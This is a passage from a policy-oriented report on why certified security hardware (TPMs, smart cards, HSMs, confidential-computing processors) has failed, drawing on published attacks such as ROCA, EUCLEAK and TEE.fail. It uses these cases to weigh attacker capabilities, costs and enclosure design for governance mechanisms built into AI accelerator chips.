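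Shared code creates another risk. The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code that vendors can build into their products, and AMD's firmware TPM uses it. In 2025 the group disclosed that a malicious command could make the code read memory it should not. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* warned that attackers might be able to read data stored in AMD's TPM, while Intel's *TPM 2.0* (2025) said the flaw might temporarily stop Intel's version from working.

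CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes two more flaws, made public in August 2026, that could both let an attacker forge attestations. Before a certificate authority vouches for an attestation key, it checks that the key is inside a genuine TPM. One flaw could let an attacker pass this check with a fake key and then sign false reports that appear to come from a real TPM. The other leaks information through the time RSA decryption takes.

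Both flaws require privileged access to the computer. This reduces the danger that outsiders pose to an ordinary user, but the owner of an AI chip would already have such access. The notice lists AMD and Intel as affected and gives the status of 31 of the 37 organisations, including NVIDIA, as unknown. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* shows that the company released fixes for several product lines between May and July, before the flaws became public.

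STMicroelectronics avoided the 2025 flaw because its TPMs do not rely on the reference code. The company says the 2026 flaw in the certificate check does not affect them either. But its own code had earlier been vulnerable to TPM-Fail. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, would bring the same trade-off to AI chips. More people could inspect the shared code, but a flaw they missed could affect accelerators from several manufacturers.

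### Why a TPM mostly serves its owner

The consortium's predecessor was the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, whose early protection profile, *TCPA TPM PP Version 1.9.7*, names Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Early critics feared that the TPM would become a kind of governance mechanism controlled by software and media companies. Ross Anderson, who later worked on the payment-terminal study, argued in the early 2000s that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". They expected, for example, that a film company could use attestation to refuse service to anyone running software it had not approved.

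Governments had similar concerns. In 2013 Germany's BSI, which itself certifies TPMs, warned that people who used Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 would lose some control over their operating system and hardware. Its certificates covered whether a TPM resisted attack, not who ought to control the computer.

TPMs have mostly protected owners from other people, for example by keeping the keys that encrypt a laptop's disk away from thieves. Owners can usually switch the TPM off or clear its keys. The protection profile also includes optional anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. A location check on an AI chip could not offer this privacy, because the regulator needs to know which chip is responding.

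Some companies do use TPMs to constrain owners. The game Valorant, for instance, requires an active TPM on Windows 11 as part of its anti-cheating measures. A player who refuses loses access to the game but can use the computer for everything else. The game company has enough leverage because it controls a service the player wants. An export-control agency has no such service to withhold from an owner who already has the chips.

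A governance mechanism would therefore need properties that a TPM doesn't have. The owner must not be able to disable it and keep using the accelerator. If it is meant to limit use, it must control the accelerator, not just report on it. Someone other than the owner must decide when its rules and firmware change. The TPM profile requires none of this, so even a TPM certified at AVA_VAN.5 would be only a component of such a mechanism.

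### China's alternative standard

China also objected to the TPM, but its concern was who designed and supplied it. Under rules dating from 1999, companies needed government approval to sell encryption products in China, and foreign TPMs generally lacked it. Computer makers often shipped machines to China with the TPM missing or disabled. In 2007 the Chinese cryptography regulator published a specification for a domestic alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module. It performed similar functions but used Chinese algorithms, now known as SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption.

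TPM 1.2 was built around RSA and the SHA-1 hash function, which left little room for a compromise on algorithms. TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers choose from a longer list that includes Chinese algorithms. China voted for TPM 2.0 when it became an international standard in 2015. The Trusted Computing Group now has a Greater China work group, and Chinese companies make TPMs that follow its specification.

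The compromise applies more to the specification than to the certification. The 2025 protection profile requires RSA, the AES cipher and two elliptic curves standardised in the United States, so a vendor can offer Chinese algorithms only alongside them. China also remains outside the main agreement for recognising Common Criteria certificates.

An AI chip standard could let each country use its own algorithms in the same way, which would address the concern that a foreign algorithm might contain a hidden weakness. A government would still need another way to find out whether the manufacturer had kept copies of the chips' keys or could sign firmware that switched the chips off. This matters more for a governance mechanism than for a TPM, because a government that misjudged the manufacturer's control could lose the use of its AI chips.

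## How certified products have failed

TPM-Fail and the attacks on British payment terminals belong to a longer list of failures in certified products. Seven other cases are well documented:

| Case | Certificate | Flaw | Unnoticed for | Affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted USB drives (2010) | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | One fixed code unlocked every drive of a type | Probably two or three years | Models from three brands | A recall and software updates |
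| Dual EC random-number generator (2013) | FIPS 140-2, various levels | Whoever chose its constants could predict its output | About a year, but NIST approved it for six more | Modules from many vendors | NIST dropped it from the standard |
| Taiwan's citizen cards (2013) | Chip: Common Criteria EAL4+. Card: FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Predictable "random" numbers | Five or six years | About 10,000 cards | The government began replacing the cards |
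| ROCA (2017) | Common Criteria EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | RSA keys with too little randomness | At least five years | At least tens of millions of devices | Estonia decided to update the digital certificates on 760,000 cards |
| Minerva (2019) | Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 | Signing time leaked the private key | About seven years | One card model, probably several more | The vendor had already dropped the product |
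| SafeNet hardware security module (2019) | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | Software bugs exposed every stored secret | Not public | One product family | The vendor patched it |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria with AVA_VAN.5 | Emissions during signing leaked the private key | 14 years | 18 Infineon chip designs | A new library and some new certificates |

### Flaws outside the tested boundary

In January 2010 the German testing firm SySS disclosed a flaw in encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, including models with FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive a code to unlock it. The code was the same for every drive of that type, so anyone who sent it could read the files without a password. The encryption itself worked correctly. NIST initially believed the fault was in the software that authorised decryption,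 not in the module it had validated. Kingston recalled its drives, and the other two companies issued updates.

An AI chip would have the same weakness if software on the owner's server checked the operating licence and the chip acted on the result without verifying it.

The Taiwanese government issues smart cards that citizens use to file taxes and sign documents online. Each card generates its own RSA keys. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret primes, and if two keys share a prime, anyone can find it with a simple calculation. A working random-number generator would practically never produce the same prime twice. Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, checked more than two million of these public keys in 45 minutes on one desktop processor and broke 103 of them. One prime, which appeared in 46 keys, was the first prime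 after 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰, which suggests that the generator had produced almost nothing but zeros. Other primes had repeating patterns, and the researchers broke 81 more keys by searching for primes with similar patterns.

According to the project's website, SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the laboratory T-Systems tested the Renesas chip for its Common Criteria certificate, and a second laboratory, DOMUS, tested the finished card for FIPS 140-2. But the Common Criteria certificate left the card's software developer to process the chip's random numbers, and the FIPS certificate applied only when the card ran in "FIPS mode". The chip had health tests that should have caught failures this extreme, but the government estimated that about 10,000 cards were issued with the tests switched off. Bernstein and colleagues still consider this a failure of certification, because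 both certificates covered a card that could run in an unsafe mode. Their judgment seems right, at least from the standpoint of a government that issued the cards because they were certified.

The government at first replaced only the cards whose keys shared a prime. After the researchers sent a longer list in June 2013, it began to trace the rest of the batch through 408 local offices. SmartFacts reported no known problem with the newer cards. A regulator that finds one AI chip with a predictable key should likewise suspect every chip from the same production run.

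Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that the Athena IDProtect smart card, like the TPM-Fail chips, leaked information through the time it took to sign. They recovered the private key in about 30 minutes with a laptop and an ordinary card reader. CRoCS's *Minerva*, the research group's account, traces the flaw to a software library that came with the card's Atmel chip. The library had a secure signing function and a fast one. Athena used the fast one despite a written warning in the library's 2009 security target that the fast functions had no protection against side-channel attacks and "must not be used for secure data".

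The card had its own certificate, which *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (Pwnie Awards, 2021) lists as EAL4+. A composite evaluation should have caught the mistake, but this one left the signing function out of the security requirements. The card's FIPS documents included a claim that it resisted side-channel attacks, but FIPS 140-2 did not require the laboratory to test that claim. Buyers could therefore read an unchecked security claim in an official document.

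### A flaw in the standard

NIST published Dual EC in 2006 as one of four approved methods for generating random numbers. It relies on two constants, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that links them. Anyone with that number and a short sample of the output could predict everything the generator produced afterwards, including cryptographic keys.

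Vendors who wanted FIPS validation for Dual EC had to use the published constants, although the standard described how to generate others. The security company RSA made Dual EC the default in its widely used BSAFE library. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested the agency had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret number.

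More careful laboratory testing could not have prevented the Dual EC weakness, because a product with the weakness followed the standard exactly. The required tests were also not very thorough. The Dual EC code in OpenSSL's validated module passed them despite a bug that made the code unusable in practice, which the OpenSSL project announced in December 2013.

For AI chips, Dual EC is the clearest reason for a rival government to distrust a certificate based on another country's standard. If the standard itself contained a backdoor, even an honest laboratory with full access to the chip would report that the chip conforms.

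### Flaws that laboratories missed

In 2019 two researchers at a cryptocurrency wallet company took control of a hardware security module (HSM) with a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, without touching its enclosure. They sent commands through the HSM's normal software interface, bypassed its access controls, and installed their own unsigned firmware, which copied out all the secrets. Their paper, *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (Ledger Donjon, 2019), reports 14 vulnerabilities. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, identified the product as Gemalto's SafeNet ProtectServer. Gemalto has fixed the vulnerabilities, but updating an HSM that an attacker had already compromised would not remove the attacker's firmware.

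FIPS testers do not have to search a module's software for memory errors as an attacker would. According to slides from the security conference Black Hat (2024), hardware security modules (HSMs) usually have certified cryptography and anti-tampering controls, but may lack standard defences against software exploits, such as randomising where programs sit in memory. The owner of an AI chip controls the computer it is plugged into and can send the chip any command, so software exploits may be a greater danger than physical attacks such as drilling.

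EUCLEAK is more troubling for Common Criteria, because evaluators at AVA_VAN.5 are supposed to look for side channels. Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab found that Infineon's cryptographic library took a variable amount of time to invert the secret random number k when creating an ECDSA signature. An attacker with a probe near the chip can record enough electromagnetic emissions in a few minutes to calculate the private key within a day. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a popular hardware key for logging in to websites.

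Infineon's engineers had tried to protect this step by having the library multiply k by a random number before inverting it, so that an observer would see only the disguised value. But the random number was 32 bits long, which is short enough for a computer to try all of the roughly four billion possibilities.

In conference slides from October 2024, Roche counts 77 certification reports for the affected chips between about 2010 and 2024, which NinjaLab rounds to 80 evaluations. Many of these evaluations covered a small change to an existing chip and could reuse earlier results, so they were not 80 independent searches for flaws. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the certificate database, notes that the same laboratory usually carries out the first evaluation and the later ones. If the laboratory overlooked the leak the first time, it had little reason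 to examine the same code differently in later evaluations.

Roche's attack also took much longer to develop than an evaluation lasts. He noticed the leak in 2022, failed to turn it into an attack, and succeeded only after working out the whole algorithm. On ENISA's smart-card scale, the attack would score about 25:

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months: 6 | Under a day: 3 |
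| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Knowledge, samples and open samples | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

This is a rough estimate, but even with bespoke equipment the total would be 29, short of the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. The chips therefore should not have received that rating. Laboratories had an advantage over Roche, since they could ask Infineon for the design. A scheme for AI chips could make better use of that advantage by requiring a different laboratory to take over the vulnerability analysis every few years.

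### One library in many products

ROCA is a flaw in how another part of Infineon's library generated RSA keys. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), worked out from the keys alone that the library built each prime as

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes, and only k and a are secret. Infineon probably chose this method because it is fast. For the smallest keys the researchers studied, it reduced the number of possible primes from about 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁹⁹. The same structure makes it possible to recognise an affected public key in microseconds and, at common key lengths, to calculate the private key.

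An attacker can break a key without having the device. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* estimates that a 2048-bit key takes on average about 50 years of work on one processor, which can be split among many. At five cents per processor-hour, that would cost roughly $22,000. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reported that a newly announced method could be more than ten times faster in some cases. Even $22,000 might be low enough to make an attack on a $30,000 AI chip worthwhile. Nemec and colleagues point out that breaking a TPM's permanent key lets an attacker pass off a fake key as one from genuine hardware, which the owner of a governed AI chip would want to do.

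The flaw spread widely because many companies used the library. Nemec and colleagues found it in identity cards, login tokens and laptops. Of the 41 laptop models they examined, ten had Infineon TPMs, and only models among those ten were vulnerable. All of the ten that dated from 2013 or later were affected. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55 per cent had vulnerable keys. Many of the devices stored the library in read-only memory, so nobody could replace it.

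Estonia's experience shows how hard it was to trace the flaw from one product to another. The researchers told Infineon about it in February 2017. On 20 June an Austrian e-health provider sent EU governments an incident report about two vulnerable card products. The report named the company that had assembled them and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library, but did not name Infineon. Estonia's cards used the same library on a different certified chip. According to Janovsky and colleagues, checking every certificate that referred to the chips in the Austrian products would not have led to the Estonian card. An investigator would have had to realise that the products shared a library.

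The Estonian government learned of the problem in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November and ran a programme to issue new digital certificates for them. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reported at the time that officials had no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw.

Janovsky and colleagues built a tool for this kind of tracing. It searches each certificate's documents for the identification numbers of other certificates and links them in a graph. For ROCA, it connected 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those. For the vulnerable TPM-Fail firmware, it found six certificates, whereas the original researchers had reported one. Someone still has to check whether each referring product is vulnerable, since it may use the chip but not the faulty function.

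Regulating AI chips would be easier if vendors had to provide a machine-readable list of every certified and uncertified component, with version numbers. Without such lists, a flaw in a shared root of trust such as Caliptra could leave several governments trying to work out which accelerators they could still trust.

Nemec and colleagues partly blame secrecy. Under the smart-card scoring method, a vendor can improve its rating by keeping its design secret. They also write that Infineon provided the library only as compiled code, even for certification. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Common Criteria rules, under which evaluators receive source code from EAL4 upwards. It may describe only what the card makers and their laboratories received.

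Openness helps outsiders find flaws but doesn't guarantee that they will. The Minerva researchers found the same kind of leak in five widely available software libraries, including the open-source libgcrypt, which had contained it for about twelve years.

### What happened to the certificates

Authorities seem to rarely end a certificate because of a published flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 Common Criteria certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests someone ended them early. Only two of those products had a known vulnerability. Schemes don't have to publish the reason, so buyers can't tell from an ended certificate whether the product is dangerous or the vendor merely stopped paying for upkeep.

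The usual remedy for a flaw in a certified product is to certify a corrected version or issue a maintenance update, a short report that extends the certificate to a slightly changed product. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates that followed a published vulnerability. One changed only the manual, to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several stated that the vulnerability was outside the target of evaluation, with the reasoning in a confidential report. None of these responses would suffice for an AI chip whose owner wants to exploit the flaw. The owner can ignore a manual, and can attack an uncertified part as easily as a certified one.

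After EUCLEAK, corrections arrived unevenly. Infineon had a patch by the time Roche published in September 2024, but NinjaLab believed the patch had not yet passed an evaluation. In October, Roche's slides listed corrected versions of the library for three of the four affected chip families, but none for the oldest, which accounted for 41 of the 77 certification reports. BSI later certified three updated TPMs. It told heise online that it was still analysing other products, and that some could receive updates while others might need "risk management". It also said that Germany's national identity card was not vulnerable. Yubico had already switched to its own library in May 2024, but only for new devices, because owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware.

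Until a patch is certified, installing it forfeits the product's certified status, so a buyer who must use certified products has to keep the version with the known flaw. Rules for AI chips should specify in advance whether the regulator will accept the flawed version or the uncertified patched one, and for how long.

A new certificate also does not always mean that old problems have been fixed. In 2018, a year after ROCA became public, Feitian's A22 smart card received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL5+. According to Roche's slides, the card contained version 1.02.013 of Infineon's library, the same version number that Nemec and colleagues associate with ROCA. The card may have avoided the faulty RSA function, but Roche used it to work out the EUCLEAK attack.

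### Assurance levels and known vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues also examined all 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared each product's name, vendor and version with the product records in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. When they checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand, 89 per cent of the matches were correct.

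Researchers linked 362 certified products to 3,114 vulnerabilities. About 59 per cent became public after the product was certified. The rest were already public, though the vendor may have fixed them before the evaluation even if the documents record no fix. The most common types were memory errors and failures to check input, much as in open-source software.

If evaluation improves security, products with higher levels should have fewer or less serious flaws. The researchers tested this with rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises:

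| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products certified at higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as others, but the vulnerabilities were less severe on average. The study calls the link with severity strong, but its correlations of about 0.3 are modest and don't show that evaluation caused the difference. A simple device that encrypts data is easier to certify at a high level than an operating system, and it would probably have fewer severe bugs even without a certificate.

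Applying these numbers to AI chips raises two further problems. The researchers left smart cards out of the analysis because the industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities for all certified smart cards, ROCA and a flaw in the NXP chips used in Google's Titan login keys. The figures therefore exclude the certified products that most resemble a tamper-resistant AI chip. The software also counts flaws in parts of a product that the certificate does not cover. For example, one network camera's certificate assumed that attackers could never connect to the camera's local network. The study would count a flaw in the camera's network connection, even though that flaw would not contradict the certificate.

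### How much the failures prove

Judging whether high-level certification works would require the failure rates of certified products and of similar uncertified ones. Neither rate is available, so ROCA and EUCLEAK are not enough to establish that it fails.

In the sec-certs data, the share of certified products with known vulnerabilities depends heavily on which products are counted. The 362 products with known vulnerabilities are about 7 per cent of all certificates, but 53 per cent of the 684 products for which the software found a matching record in the vulnerability database. The 7 per cent figure is too low because many flaws never reach the database. The 53 per cent figure is probably too high because a product often gets a record there only when someone reports a flaw in it.

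Researchers also choose which products to attack. Roche turned to Infineon's chips because they were the most common in login tokens, and a flaw in an obscure chip would have attracted less attention. Popular products may therefore look less secure than they are. But criminals and intelligence agencies don't publish their successful attacks, so the public record omits some of the most important failures.

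The Minerva study reported the products that passed its test as well as those that failed. One of the 12 smart cards leaked information through its signing time, compared with five of the 14 software libraries. Smart cards are usually certified and many software libraries are not, so this is weak evidence that certification, or the engineering that goes with it, helps. The samples are small, and some of the cards may not have been certified. Passing the test also did not mean that a card was secure. EUCLEAK later affected the product lines of two cards that passed, a Feitian A22 and a card with Infineon's SLE78 chip.

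Certification may also make an attack harder without preventing it. Roche needed about two years, special equipment and physical access to the device. Janovsky and colleagues quote the NinjaLab researchers behind the Titan attack as saying that attacking a commercial secure chip without inside knowledge is usually very hard. Even after EUCLEAK, NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because they would be more exposed to phishing without them. Ledger's *a note on recent research* similarly argues that the flaws its team found do not discredit HSMs in general, though Ledger has a commercial interest in secure hardware. But attacks tend to get easier after they are published. According to the Pwnie Awards, the Minerva researchers' improved method reduced the number of signatures needed for TPM-Fail from about 40,000 to 900.

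The record suggests that a certificate, even at the highest level of vulnerability testing, is not strong evidence that no practical attack exists. It is better evidence that an attack within the certificate's scope will require skill and time.

The seven attacks exploited bad random numbers, ordinary software bugs, and signals that leaked from the device. None required breaking through a tamper-responding enclosure or cutting into a chip. This could partly be because the equipment for invasive attacks is too expensive for many academics. Still, a designer who spent most of the security budget on an AI chip's enclosure would be neglecting the kinds of flaw that have most often defeated certified products.

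The failures also tended to affect a whole product line at once. A flaw like ROCA would expose every AI chip with the same library, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them in several countries, even if each chip had its own key. Until the vendor had replaced the keys on all the affected chips, a regulator would need another way to check them, such as physical inspection.

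## Deciding which attackers an AI chip must withstand

A certificate covers only the attackers that its security target describes. The owner of an AI chip could be a smuggler with a few hundred chips in a warehouse, or a government whose semiconductor laboratories might let it quickly get past defences that would stop the smuggler.

### Four possible attackers

The table compares four owners who might want to defeat a governance mechanism. The sums of money and numbers of chips are rough assumptions. The staff numbers for companies and states mostly follow Petrie and Aarne.

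| | Smuggler | Cloud operator | AI company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A few million dollars | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions | Billions |
| Time | Months, before the chips lose resale value | Years | Months, because rivals keep training | Years |
| Chips to experiment on | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands | Thousands, and perhaps access to the design |
| Expert staff | A few contractors | A few trusted employees | A few trusted employees, perhaps dozens | Hundreds in secret, thousands in the open |
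| Need for secrecy | Low once the chips have arrived | High | High | High until it openly breaks the agreement |

The need for secrecy may limit an attacker as much as its budget does. A company that attacked its own chips would probably trust only a few employees with the work, because any of them could report it. It might also attack only the few chips it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne point out, though, that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's emissions fraud. A smuggler has less money but also less need for secrecy, because once the chips reach a country that admits no inspectors, the new owner can take them apart openly.

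Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by the methods they are likely to use. Commercial firms would mostly alter firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could add side-channel and voltage attacks, using tools that anyone can buy. States could also edit circuits directly, but Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat because it would affect every chip in a production run. Petrie and Aarne similarly worry that, under a treaty, a state that helps design the hardware could leave a subtle weakness in it, such as an enclosure that gives way to one particular laser attack. A laboratory that tests finished samples could easily miss this.

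The tiers don't fit AI companies well. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the hardware a leading developer uses. A company with that many chips is a commercial firm, but it could afford to destroy more chips than most state laboratories will ever have.

### Where the points method strains

The top grade of the smart-card scoring method has no upper limit. Points for time stop rising at four months, and points for a single machine stop rising at €200,000. An attack that takes five months on a €300,000 machine therefore gets the same points for time and equipment as one that takes five years on a €30 million machine. A skilled commercial laboratory could carry out the first attack, while the second probably requires a state.

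Some of the points also measure obstacles that a large owner doesn't face. Suppose the easiest attack on a chip scores 31, including 3 points for needing more than 100 sample chips to find it and 2 for needing restricted manuals. A cloud operator already has the chips and the manuals. Without those 5 points, the attack scores 26, and the chip would pass only AVA_VAN.4.

The need for sample chips is a real obstacle when the attacker has to repeat the attack. If the owner must ruin 100 chips at $30,000 each to extract one key, each key costs $3 million and almost nobody would bother. Yet the method gives at most 6 points for this and none for the risk of being caught.

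### What an attack costs per chip

An owner pays to find an attack once and pays to repeat it on every chip. If finding it costs F, repeating it costs c, and the owner attacks N chips, the average cost per chip is

F/N + c

The attack is financially worthwhile if this is less than V, the amount the owner gains by freeing one chip from the mechanism. In a hypothetical example, V is $30,000, the full price of a chip that would otherwise be useless to its owner, and F is $5 million, which would pay ten specialists for two years and buy some equipment.

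If all the chips share one secret, the owner can load the stolen secret onto each chip for perhaps $10. If each chip has its own key, extracting one costs an assumed $20,000 in labour and machine time.

| Chips attacked | Cost per chip, shared secret | Cost per chip, unique keys |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,010 | $70,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,010 | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $510 | $20,500 |
| 100,000 | $60 | $20,050 |

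The attack breaks even at N = F/(V − c), which is about 167 chips with a shared secret and 500 with unique keys. Unique keys alone therefore do not protect a large fleet in this example. Doubling the cost of finding the attack would not help much either, since it adds only $500 per chip for an owner of 10,000 chips. Raising the cost of repeating the attack to $30,000 per chip would make it unprofitable for any number of chips.

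A tamper response can raise that cost cheaply. Suppose one attempt in five sets off the response and destroys the chip. Five attempts then cost the attacker $100,000 in labour and one $30,000 chip, and the other four chips are freed. Each freed chip therefore costs $32,500, before the cost of finding the attack.

These results depend heavily on V. A company that cannot legally buy unrestricted chips may pay well above the normal price, and a state may barely consider the price. Time may limit a state more than money does. If a workstation can process one chip a day, it would need about 27 years to process 10,000 chips, and 20 workstations would need about 500 days.

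Ansari argues that attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. Petrie and Aarne are less sure, because they think a state could set up a systematic process for disabling the mechanisms, and they say the cost per device is difficult to estimate. If the cost were $20,000 per chip, disabling the mechanisms on 100,000 chips would cost $2 billion, which might deter a state that paid $3 billion for them. At $2,000 per chip, the total would be $200 million, which probably would not. Ansari's conclusion may be right, but it depends on a cost per chip that nobody has published. An evaluation laboratory could estimate that cost, and a regulator would learn more from the estimate than from a total score.

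### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. Intel and AMD sell server processors with confidential computing features, called SGX, TDX and SEV, which encrypt a customer's data in memory. In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on them:

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 | Both companies: out of scope |
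| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | About $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA GPU attestation that relies on them | Under $1,000 | Intel: still out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |

The costs for the first two come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that helped develop Battering RAM, and from The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025). All three attacks use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven warns that someone with access to the motherboard can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace, so an inspector looking only for damage would find nothing.

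Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts and describe it as within reach of hobbyists. On ENISA's smart-card scale, the lower price moves the equipment from "specialised" to "standard" and reduces the attack's score by 4 points.

TEE.fail also shows how an attacker can get around unique keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and could then sign false reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's check without breaking a GPU. They presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own and ran their work without any protection. Unique keys increase the work needed to attack each chip only if the relying party ties each key to one chip and notices when the key is used elsewhere. Some services have since begun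 to accept only listed processors in known locations.

### What it means that the vendors excluded these attacks

Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It also said that an optional integrity feature on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position for newer servers, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out mitigations. Neither company had claimed to stop these attacks.

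*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design protects against the cloud company as the operator of the server's software but assumes that the company won't attack the hardware. A bank can accept that assumption because it can choose a reputable host, but an export-control agency can't, because the host is the party it suspects. If a product's security target also excluded hardware attacks, the product could pass at AVA_VAN.5 even though a €50 device could defeat it.

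The exclusion also means that a vendor has no duty to act when someone publishes an attack it never claimed to stop. Sometimes the vendor cannot fix the flaw. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption circuits in its current processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. Vendors sometimes do more than they promised. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a physical attack that was outside its claims, but a regulator could not have required them.

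Tools for verifying AI work can inherit the same gap. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a system for proving properties of AI models that relies on Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100. The system does not aim to defend against attacks on the memory connection or the physical swapping of GPUs. A governance mechanism built this way would not be protected against its most likely attacker.

One proposed remedy is to prove where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) pairs the usual attestation with a second one, signed by the cloud provider, to show that the machine is in a data centre outside the attacker's reach. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better. But the guards don't help if the suspected attacker employs them. The approach might therefore suit a regulator who trusts a large cloud company to watch its customers, but it would do little for a treaty between states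 that run their own data centres.

Software attacks are also a concern. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD servers that works every time, needs no physical access and can forge attestations. Once an owner has the software for an attack like this, repeating it on another machine takes almost no extra money or effort.

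### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A chip maker could block attacks on the memory connection by sealing the processors, their memory and the wiring inside a tamper-responding enclosure. FIPS 140 Level 4 devices already have such enclosures, but those enclosures don't have to let out an AI chip's 1,200 watts of heat.

Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the protective boundary. One is a thin layer between the chip and its cooler, which would have to conduct heat very well. For a chip with an area of 16 square centimetres, moving 1,200 watts through 0.1 millimetres of ordinary plastic would take a temperature difference of about 375°C. A material that conducts heat 25 times better would reduce this to about 15°C.

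The boundary could instead include the cooler. Air cooling then requires openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metallised foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. They also suggest a radio sensor to check that nobody has disturbed the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second liquid. This last design looks the easiest to defend because no coolant crosses the boundary, but it adds parts that can fail.

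Failures are a problem because nobody should be able to open the enclosure after the maker has closed it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, mostly by hardware faults. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about 14 interruptions a year, not all of which would require a repair. The maker could include spare chips, which is easier in NVIDIA's racks than in Google's grid-like networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data. Otherwise technicians would need supervised access, and an owner might use a repair visit to hide tampering.

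A larger enclosure is quicker to design, but it lets an attacker spread the cost of one break-in over many chips. If opening a rack of 72 chips costs $20,000 and no other protection remains inside, the attacker has paid only about $280 per chip. An enclosure around each chip forces the attacker to start again for each one. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two, so that the outer enclosure keeps tools away from the inner one.

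False alarms limit how sensitive the sensors can be. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every thousand years would still destroy about 100 chips a year, worth $3 million. At one per century, the annual loss would be $30 million. Owners would press for less sensitive sensors, which would also make it easier for attackers to avoid detection.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids some of these problems. It derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities, in this case those of the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. It needs no battery. But Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless active sensors work alongside it. Destroying the key would also disable the chip only if the key unlocked something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. If every chip uses the same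 firmware, one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it, and destroying the key would then no longer disable any of the chips.

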